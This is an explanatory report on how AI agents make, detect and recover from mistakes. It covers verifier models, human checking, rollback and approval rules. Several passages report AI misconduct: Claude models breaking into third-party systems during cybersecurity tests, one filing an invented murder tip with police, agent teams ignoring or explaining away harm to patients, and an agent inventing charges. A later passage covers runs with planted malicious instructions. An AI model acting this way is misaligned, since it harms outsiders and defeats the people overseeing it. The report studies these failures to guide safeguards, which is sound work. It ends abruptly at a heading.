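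In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

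Teams tended to sacrifice patient care, catching a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The share was about 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than five points lower for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at three points. Evidently, neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's result on another task reliably predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

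Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. An AI model read the record of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in teams that did notice harm were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

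Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than the basic team. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not assign those behaviours at random, so the adjustment alone cannot prove they caused the gap. The link was also much weaker in the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

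Many of the obvious remedies were unreliable:

- Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not reliably elsewhere.
- Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work.
- Neither did requiring programmers to report any safety concern to the manager.

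The last of these, a rule about when to ask, probably failed because it applies only after an agent has noticed a problem, and agents working on their own parts seldom ran the whole program.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. This brought testing and fixing back to about the level of a single agent, although the results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable arrangement added a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task. On the news task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. The specification did not make agents test more, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it led agents to make more cautious choices within their own parts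 of the work.

They also tried a similar pairing on teams writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent, and adding the specification raised it further. All of these experiments used Claude models.

The programmers in these teams kept too closely to their assignments, while the models in the cybersecurity tests went far beyond what their testers intended. A blanket instruction to stay within scope might have helped prevent the break-ins, but it would probably make the teams perform worse. In both settings, an agent had evidence of harm and could have reported it or stopped.

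### Bad judgement or bad instructions?

Some commentators put most of the blame for these incidents on the people who set up the tests. McKerchar considered an earlier break-in involving OpenAI's models mainly a failure of containment, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the test environment had accidentally misled the models. A human contractor told that a network was fictional might well have attacked it too.

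Better instructions and a working way to stop would probably have prevented some of the harm. The prompts never stated which systems were in scope. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often.

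Operational failures cannot explain all of this behaviour. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The company changed its mind after running the experiments on Mythos 5, which mostly carried on when the instructions stayed the same and the evidence changed. The difference between 80% and 30% in the same simulated test must also come from the models. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, so accidental access cannot explain the results there either. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

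The police tip is the clearest case of bad judgement. Few people asked to try out some webpages would invent an eyewitness account of a murder, whether or not their instructions mentioned forms. Delegation relies on this kind of common sense because short instructions always leave gaps.

In everyday use, the user and the agent are often both at fault. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes giving a coding agent what he thought was a simple task and watching it go to extreme lengths to finish. He mostly blames himself, because the agent took advantage of his lapses in common sense, but he also says that it overstepped some clear boundaries. Tighter permissions would have limited what the agent could do, whoever was more to blame. But permissions only cover dangers that somebody thought of in advance, such as the five covered by the rules for the webpage test.

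## Who can tell that an agent has gone wrong?

When permissions fail to prevent a mistake, the agent, its environment, a second AI model or the user has to catch it. Suppose the expenses agent enters €81 for a taxi receipt of €18. The agent might spot the error while checking its totals, or the finance form might reject it for exceeding a limit on taxi fares. A second model could compare the spreadsheet with the receipts, and so could the manager. If none of them catches the error, the finance office pays €63 too much.

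### The agent and its environment

Agents seldom notice their mistakes without an error message. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges read what each agent wrote after its first mistake and record whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong. In most runs the agent did, but usually only after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. The researchers treat this result as a rough indication because the samples were fairly small.

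One likely reason is that an agent tends to check its work against the same belief that caused the mistake. If it compares its total with its own list of amounts, the €81 will be in both.

Error messages and failing tests don't depend on the agent's beliefs. They are most useful in software engineering, where agents didn't notice the first mistake on their own in 76% of cases, but a failing test often exposed it. However, a test detects only the kinds of errors it was designed to detect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, describes how the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications, reversed the logic of an access check, so that it admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. Because the code ran, the publishing process didn't catch the error. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697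 user records.

Tests can also be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a software project written entirely by Claude and found 15 errors that the model fixed before saving its work, out of 105 occasions when it wrote code. Eight were errors in the tests and three were cases where Claude hadn't updated the tests, so only four were in the code being tested. When a test fails, the agent may therefore have to work out whether to change the test or the code.

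### Asking a second model

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a step or a result is correct. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as verifiers on 1,423 of their labelled runs. Each model read a run and gave the number of the first wrong step, or reported that there wasn't one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the software runs that contained a mistake, but it found the exact step where the mistake occurred in only 26.8% of them. GPT-5.5 did best on the computer-use runs, at 32.3%. Counting answers within three steps of the right one as correct raised the best scores to about 50%. On the much shorter runs in biological data analysis, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time.

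Long runs are harder to judge partly because the judge has to accept every correct step before the first mistake. In the software runs, that mistake typically came after about 14 correct steps. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps would accept all 14 only 49% of the time (0.95^14).

Rahman and colleagues say it is far easier for models to detect whether a run contains a mistake at all. They base this on F1, a score that combines the share of bad runs a judge catches with the share of runs it flags that are actually bad. The best F1 scores were 70% for software and 88% for computer use. However, three quarters of the computer-use runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. On software runs, it would score 68%, higher than five of the six models.

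The published figures also allow a calculation of how often each judge flagged good runs:

| Judge | Bad software runs flagged | Good software runs flagged | Bad computer-use runs flagged | Good computer-use runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught most of the bad runs largely because it flagged most runs. Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms on software but missed two thirds of the bad runs.

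### What judges miss and what they imagine

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why judges go wrong. They took 1,000 runs from tests of web research, tool use and customer service, and had people label all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, agreed with the labels on 81.6% of steps, not far below the 89.1% agreement between two people labelling the same steps.

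The same model correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs. This looks much better than the results from Rahman and colleagues, but these runs were mostly shorter and models also got credit for recognising error-free ones. On the longest quarter of the runs, models' scores on this measure fell by 11 to 22 percentage points.

Judges tended to miss factual errors and broken rules that were small or buried in long text. They also missed when agents kept repeating a failed action or misused tools in subtle ways. Sometimes they flagged correct steps because they read too much into a rule or imagined one. A judge of the expenses claim might miss the €81 taxi in a long table and object that the agent opened the travel policy without permission.

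The models in *AgentProcessBench* tended to approve steps, whereas GPT-5.5 tended to flag runs in the other test. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so a user can't correct for it without testing the judge first.

Judges can also notice a problem and approve the work anyway. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong changes to software. Claude Haiku, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong changes, but its comments identified the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task did not require. A user who read only the verdicts would not have learned about those 16 defects.

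### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 397 billion for one of the six judges.

Their human labels recorded which steps were wrong but not why. They therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash the runs together with the labels, had it write an explanation for each step, and kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels exactly. They trained Scout on 1,904 runs in two stages:

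1. Scout learned to reproduce the written analyses.
2. Scout wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and a program scored them against the human labels. Training then made the higher-scoring kind more likely.

The scoring rule in the second stage mattered because about 91% of the steps in the training data were correct. A lazy judge could do well on many measures by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers used two quantities: recall on correct steps (the share of correct steps that Scout calls correct) and recall on wrong steps (the share of wrong steps that it calls wrong). Here is how three judges would score on a run with 27 correct steps and three wrong ones:

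| What the judge does | Labels that are right | Average of the two recalls | Product of the two recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches two mistakes but also flags three correct steps | 87% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The judge that approves every step would rank first if the score were the number of correct labels. Its recall is 1 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, so averaging the two would still give it 0.5, while multiplying them gives it 0.

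Early in training, if all four analyses of a run miss every mistake, the product is zero for each, and Scout has no better example to learn from. The researchers therefore made the product worth 70% of the reward and gave the other 30% for correctly saying whether the run contained any mistake. For a run without mistakes, Scout earned the 70% only by calling every step correct.

In their tests, Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the far larger judges did. It also found mistakes in the scientific runs, although its training had not covered that field.

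### Choosing among several attempts

A verifier can be useful without finding the exact mistake, because ranking several attempts at a task requires only a rough estimate of which is best. Rahman and colleagues had Scout estimate how likely each attempt was to be correct, then kept the top one. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on BixBench, the biology test, from 50.1% to 53.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the attempts, the success rate was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

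The large gain amounts to seven or eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from terminal work, which probably helped.

This method works only if at least one attempt is good and the discarded attempts do no harm. The manager could have the agent prepare the expenses claim five times and keep the best version, but could not have it email finance five times.

### Can a model check its own work?

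Users of the strongest available model have no stronger one to check it, but a second look by the same model might help. In Anthropic's experiments on the break-ins, fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the original had explained away.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, tested this idea on long office and programming tasks. The same model did the work and the checking, in separate sessions:

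1. The model attempts the task ten times.
2. In a new session, it finds points on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the source files.
3. In another new session, it looks for errors in the points on which all the attempts agree.
4. A final session reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

In one illustration, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. A majority vote would choose 100 million. Comparing the reports shows that 120 million is the right figure, and a separate check of the source shows that all three attempts gave the currency as dollars when it should be euros.

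Across five tests, this procedure raised average scores from just under 50 by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the model only read the ten attempts and picked one, scores rose by 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. When it could also open the source files, they rose by about two. In the full procedure, which uses separate sessions and a written list of common errors, choosing an attempt raised scores by more than four points, and the corrections added the rest.

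A model can therefore catch some of its own mistakes if it has evidence to check against, but agreement among its attempts is weak evidence that an answer is right. In one of the tests, all ten attempts by Opus 4.8 agreed on some values, and 34% of those values were wrong. When the checker missed one of these shared errors, it had usually confirmed a correct earlier result, but the mistake was in a later step. Ten attempts per task also cost much more than one, and the checking adds further delay.

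### When most alarms are false

The tests above contain a much higher share of bad runs than a good agent would produce, so alarms look more reliable in them than they would be in practice. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 expense claims and 5% of them are bad. A detector catches 80% of the bad claims and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It will raise 40 real alarms (80% of 50) and 95 false ones (10% of 950), so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

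In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad, r the share of bad runs that the detector catches and f the share of good runs that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to the same detector with better and worse agents.

| Share of runs that are bad | Alarms that are real | Unflagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
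| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

As an agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector hasn't changed. If 5% of runs were bad, a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on software runs would flag more than half of all runs, and only about 7% of the flagged runs would actually be bad.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still save time. In the original example, the manager would check 135 claims instead of 1,000 and could find up to 40 of the 50 bad ones. But a manager who finds nothing wrong in seven out of ten alarms may start ignoring the alarms, as people do with repeated approval prompts.

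### How often people catch the mistake

Most organisations still depend on people to notice when an agent has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that people miss about half of an agent's errors, or more.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

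Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

| Stage reached in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the other two defects in different ways.) The largest drop was between the first two rows of the table. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

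Participants seldom realized they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. Some of this vigilance may fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so the drop may be partly chance.

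People also miss many errors when they check an agent's answers to research questions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one study, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

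The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the original. Participants who spotted an error took an average of 3.8 minutes with the new interface and 4.5 with the original. But going by the published figures, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new one also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven.

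### What checking costs

In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the code, so finding the defect probably added less than five minutes.

The amount of checking needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

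Suppose the manager takes four minutes to check a claim and catches 54% of the bad ones, as in the web-browsing study. Checking all 1,000 claims would take 67 hours and catch about 27 of the 50 bad ones. Checking only the 135 that the detector flagged would take nine hours and catch about 22.

This assumes that the errors a detector misses are no harder for people to spot than the ones it catches. If they are harder, the manager would catch more than 22 of the flagged claims, and a full check would add even less. The manager might also catch fewer bad claims under either plan, because people probably look less carefully when 19 claims out of 20 are fine than when half the answers are wrong, as they were in the web-browsing study.

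## What lets an agent recover from a mistake?

An agent can be good at noticing its mistakes but bad at repairing them, or the reverse. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents usually overlooked their first mistake but still solved 72% of the tasks, because tests exposed the error and confirmed the fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they had much less feedback for checking a repair.

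The researchers did not try removing the tests, and the two groups of runs also differed in their tasks, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Repairs are common in successful runs, however. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the agent hit an error and then fixed it in 39% to 44% of its successful runs on 36 command-line tasks, depending on how the researchers had trained it.

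### How much a repair is worth

Suppose an agent gets a share q of its steps wrong. The agent or its environment detects a share d of those errors, and the agent repairs a share r of the detected ones. The rate at which lasting errors enter the work is then:

q × (1 − d × r)

When errors are rare, repair therefore lets the agent complete tasks 1 / (1 − d × r) times as long at the same 50% success rate. The table shows the effect for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

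| Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | All errors repaired | Length multiplied by | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1 | 69 steps |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1.1 | 76 steps |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 1.7 | 115 steps |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 | 693 steps |

Detecting more mistakes helps little if an agent cannot fix them, as the second row shows. If the recovery rates that Rahman and colleagues measured applied to every mistake, recovery would let agents complete software tasks 3.6 times as long, but computer-use tasks only 1.2 times as long. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a repaired error has no further effect, when errors that stay in an agent's context can lead to more errors.

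### Finding where the error began

An agent often has to find where an error began before it can repair it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to locate an error separately from the abilities to notice and repair it. They identified the step where each of 619 failed runs on long computer tasks had gone wrong, then restarted the agent at up to six points, from immediately after the error to 25 steps later. They ran each restart once with no hint, once with a warning that an error had occurred, and once with the error's location. The table shows how often the three strongest models then completed the task.

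| Model | No hint | Told there was an error | Told where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 22% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12% | 18% | 31% |

Warning agents that they had made a mistake raised their recovery rate by about six percentage points, and giving them the mistake's location raised it by about 19. A manager who tells an expenses agent "you skipped the second hotel bill" will probably get a better correction than one who says "the total is wrong".

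These rates understate how well the models recover in general, because the researchers used only runs that had failed. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, so the failed runs were mostly hard cases.

When agents weren't told where an error began, they tended to fix its visible effects. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges instead. The false charges ended up in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong. In tasks that involved several applications, agents returned to the application where the error began in only 33% of runs, and no run recovered without doing so. Telling them where it began raised that share to 93%, but only about a tenth of the runs in which they went back succeeded.

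Recovery also became less likely as more steps passed after the error. Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time when restarted immediately after the error and 18% of the time when restarted 20 steps later. At 25 steps, when the agent could no longer see the screenshot from the error, no model recovered. The evidence for this final drop is weaker than for the gradual decline, because the published percentages imply only seven restarts at 25 steps for Opus 4.8 and ten for Kimi-K3.

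### Training agents to recover

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured how often a small open model, Qwen3-8B, corrected itself during ordinary work with software tools. An AI judge found errors in 19.5% of its steps. The model later corrected 18.7% of those errors. Among runs with at least one error, it corrected every error in 14.2%. On τ²-bench, a customer service test, that share was only 3.4%.

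Li and Cai then trained the model on examples of recovery:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, while the software saves the state of the environment after each action.
2. The software looks for places where attempts that began identically went on to earn different scores. It also looks for loops, in which the agent repeats itself.
3. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent resumes from a saved state with the hint in its context.
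4. Training rewards the new actions according to how much they improved on the original result. It removes the hint first, so that the model learns to recover without one.

The model's average score on two tests rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning added about 1.7 points, a more precise way of crediting individual actions added 1.9, and the recovery examples added 2.1. The share of errors the model corrected rose only from about 19% to 21%. By the formula above, that would lengthen the tasks it could complete by about 3%, so most of the improvement probably came from making fewer errors.

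Hu and colleagues got a larger effect by training a 35-billion-parameter model on 8,577 successful repairs. Its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%, while training on runs without errors left the rate unchanged. The repair-trained model still never recovered from an error 20 or more steps old.

### Retrying, replanning and starting again

The simplest response to a failed action is to retry it, which suits temporary faults such as a dropped connection. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test that takes place in a survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit errors this way, but some were very inefficient. One received 468 rejections for choosing invalid building sites before it got seven commands right.

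Retrying is dangerous when the first attempt may have worked. If a payment site takes the money and then times out, sending the request again could charge the user twice. Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each request so that the recipient can ignore a duplicate. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, an agent rewrites the request each time, so the new one may not match the old key.

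An agent can also replan, but this doesn't necessarily change what it believes. In the same study, an AI model annotated 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. In 34 of them, the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. Because the sample included only failed runs, it was bound to contain few successful repairs. Still, the annotations suggest that these repairs typically failed because the new plan kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those.

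Restarting with a clean context removes false beliefs, but it can also discard good work. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared restarting with carrying on in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents that restarted after each failed submission, with notes on their earlier attempts, completed 70.8% of the tasks, while agents that carried on completed 78.7%. On another task, the agent restarted 26 times and kept failing in different ways because each restart discarded correct repairs.

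A harness can reduce this loss by dividing the work among agents with short contexts and saving the results between them. Bansal, Jindal and Wang (2026), in *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap*, tried this for converting American state bills into a strict legal format. When a single agent did all the work in one long context, 8% of the documents scored below 0.70 out of 1. When specialised agents did it with the same tools and saved their results, 4% did. The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from saving results, because the agents were also specialised and had shorter contexts.

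### Saving work along the way

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets 5% of them wrong, and it notices every error at once. If each error sends it back to the beginning, the average number of steps it needs is:

(0.95^−100 − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 3,360

If the agent saves its work every ten steps, it has to redo at most ten steps after an error. With a 5% chance of error at each step, each stretch of ten takes an average of (0.95^−10 − 1) / 0.05, or about 13.4 steps, and a 100-step task takes about 134.

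| How often the agent saves | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Never | 3,360 |
| Every 50 steps | 480 |
| Every 20 steps | 179 |
| Every 10 steps | 134 |
| Every step | 105 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few checkpoints. Saving after every step instead of every ten would avoid only 29 more repeated steps, and each save takes some time and storage.

Checkpoints save time, but they don't fix errors that the agent misses. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right, notices 90% of its errors at once, and never notices the rest. It then saves the unnoticed errors along with the correct work. The chance that any saved step is right is 0.95 / 0.955, or about 99.5%, and the chance that all 100 are right is 59%, however often the agent saves. If it notices only half of its errors, the chance that all 100 are right falls to 7%.

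An error noticed late can also end up in a checkpoint. If the agent saves every ten steps and notices an error six steps late, there is a 60% chance that it has already saved the corrupted work. If it notices ten or more steps late, it certainly has. In the runs that Hu and colleagues studied, errors of perception, planning and judging when to stop went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. An agent that kept only its latest checkpoint would return to the same error each time it restored its work. The harness has to keep older checkpoints too, and the agent has to work out which ones were saved before the error.

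*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was present from the start in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

### Experiments with rollback

Zhuang and colleagues built a system that saves an agent's context and files together at every step. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, then adds the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88%. The researchers also resumed each of 50 stuck runs in two ways, and found that rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agent carried on from where it was.

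They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Rewind context and files, and keep a note | 88% |
| Rewind files only, and keep a note | 66% |
| Carry on without rewinding | 62% |
| Rewind context and files, but keep no note | 51% |
| Rewind context only, and keep a note | 44% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding at all. Without a note, the agent could repeat the failed attempt. When only its context was rewound, its memory no longer matched the files it was working on.

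After each submission, the agent in the full system received the first requirement it had failed, which is feedback office workers rarely get. An agent handling expenses would have to detect a wrong claim without it.

An agent can also do worse if it rolls back too readily. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several recovery methods on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and web research. With the model DeepSeek-V3, an agent with no recovery method averaged 63%, while one using an existing rollback method averaged 48%. The paper's own method, which had a reviewer decide whether to go back and how far, averaged 69%. On the science tasks, it went back about once per task, compared with about three times for the existing method.

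Yu and colleagues also found that rollback worked best when combined with notes on what had gone wrong. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 68% of the time without rollback or notes. Rollback alone raised this to 69%, notes alone to 70%, and the two together to 77%.

### Handing the task back

When an agent cannot repair a mistake, it can return the task to a person, who has less work to do if the agent can identify which part needs attention. Bansal and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in their legal documents were in citations and amendments, so an editor could check those instead of rereading every bill. They regard expert review as a permanent part of the system. Their main unsolved problem is getting confidence ratings good enough to decide which cases to send to the editor.

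The person also needs to know what the agent has already changed. A manager who takes over a half-finished expenses claim without knowing that the agent has emailed a draft to finance may send a second, conflicting version.

### What an undo leaves behind

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
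- The agent has the authority to restore it without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An email to the finance office fails the last condition once it arrives. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, of which 333 only read information. They put 31 of the other 203 in the class for exact restoration and 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with only half, and rated most of the rest as harder to undo than the draft labels indicated.

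An undo can also destroy other people's work. If the agent edits a shared document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy, the colleague's paragraph disappears. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program that merged the versions kept both people's changes when they were in different paragraphs and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

Going back to a checkpoint can make an agent repeat something it has already done. If the expenses agent emails the claim at step 29 and then returns to step 18, it may send the claim again when it reaches that step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that restored agents could repeat payments or restore revoked permissions. The remedy is to log such actions outside the checkpoint and give the restored agent the logged result instead of letting it act again. Only 27 of the 435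 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

When an action can't be undone exactly, a second action may offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's local files and carries out offsetting actions on remote services, which adds about 3% to running time. Offsetting an action doesn't erase it, since the recipient of a mistaken email, for example, may read it before a correction arrives. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes showing users a preview of each rollback that marks the effects it can't reverse, so that they don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

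### Previews, delays and narrow permissions

Disclosures and many payments are irreversible, so the protection has to come before the action. A preview shows the user what the agent is about to do, but it has the same drawbacks as any other approval prompt.

Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends deciding before deployment which actions should have a cancellation window. The window helps only if somebody notices the error before it closes, and it delays correct actions too. An hour's delay would not have stopped Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic did not discover it until ten weeks later.

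Narrow permissions limit the harm from an agent's mistakes even when nobody is watching. An expenses agent that can draft emails but not send them cannot send a wrong claim to finance. But the manager then has to send every claim, including the correct ones.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different approval rules would interrupt people, using 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 of the runs nothing was wrong, and in the other 949 someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

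| When the agent must ask | Requests per harmless run | Harmful actions it would have asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Before the most severe actions | 0.9 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any change | 1.6 | 18 of 29 |
| Before any change, and before contacting unapproved websites after reading data | 1.6 | 29 of 29 |

The strictest rule needed only nine more requests than the middle one across all the harmless runs. It covered 11 more harmful actions because it treated a visit to a website as a possible leak. If each request takes €2 worth of the manager's time, as in the earlier example, either of the stricter rules would cost about €3 per run. The table counts requests, not refusals, so a user could still have approved a harmful action. The harmful actions came from attacks, and a rule that covers those may miss an agent's own mistakes.

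Automatic refusals spare the user these interruptions, but they can block necessary work. Zhuang and colleagues tried a version of their agent in which a second AI model rejected any action it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 did much worse with this monitor than when it carried on after its mistakes, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about the same either way.

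## What does a visible mistake do to people's trust in an AI system?

When a mistake gets past every check and repair and the user finds it, the user has to decide how much to rely on the system next time. Psychologists studied this decision long before AI agents existed. In most of their experiments, a machine runs a simple process or gives advice, and the experimenter makes sure every participant learns when it goes wrong.

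### Early experiments with faulty machines

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults and repeatedly asked participants how much they trusted the system. Trust dropped when a fault appeared and took several trials to recover, even though the pump was already working normally again. In their statistical model, trust on each trial depended partly on trust on the trial before, so one fault kept ratings lower for some time.

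Poornima Madhavan and colleagues showed in 2006 that trust also depends on the kind of error. Their participants searched for targets on a screen with an automated aid, which missed easy targets for some people and only difficult ones for others. Those who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and their overall performance suffered as a result.

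Kartik Hosanagar, who co-directs a research group on people and AI at the Wharton School, thinks people treat today's AI systems the same way. In a comment published by Science Says, a marketing newsletter, he argues that people give more weight to AI's failures on easy cases than to the harder cases where it is most useful. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the 2006 results.

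### Algorithm aversion

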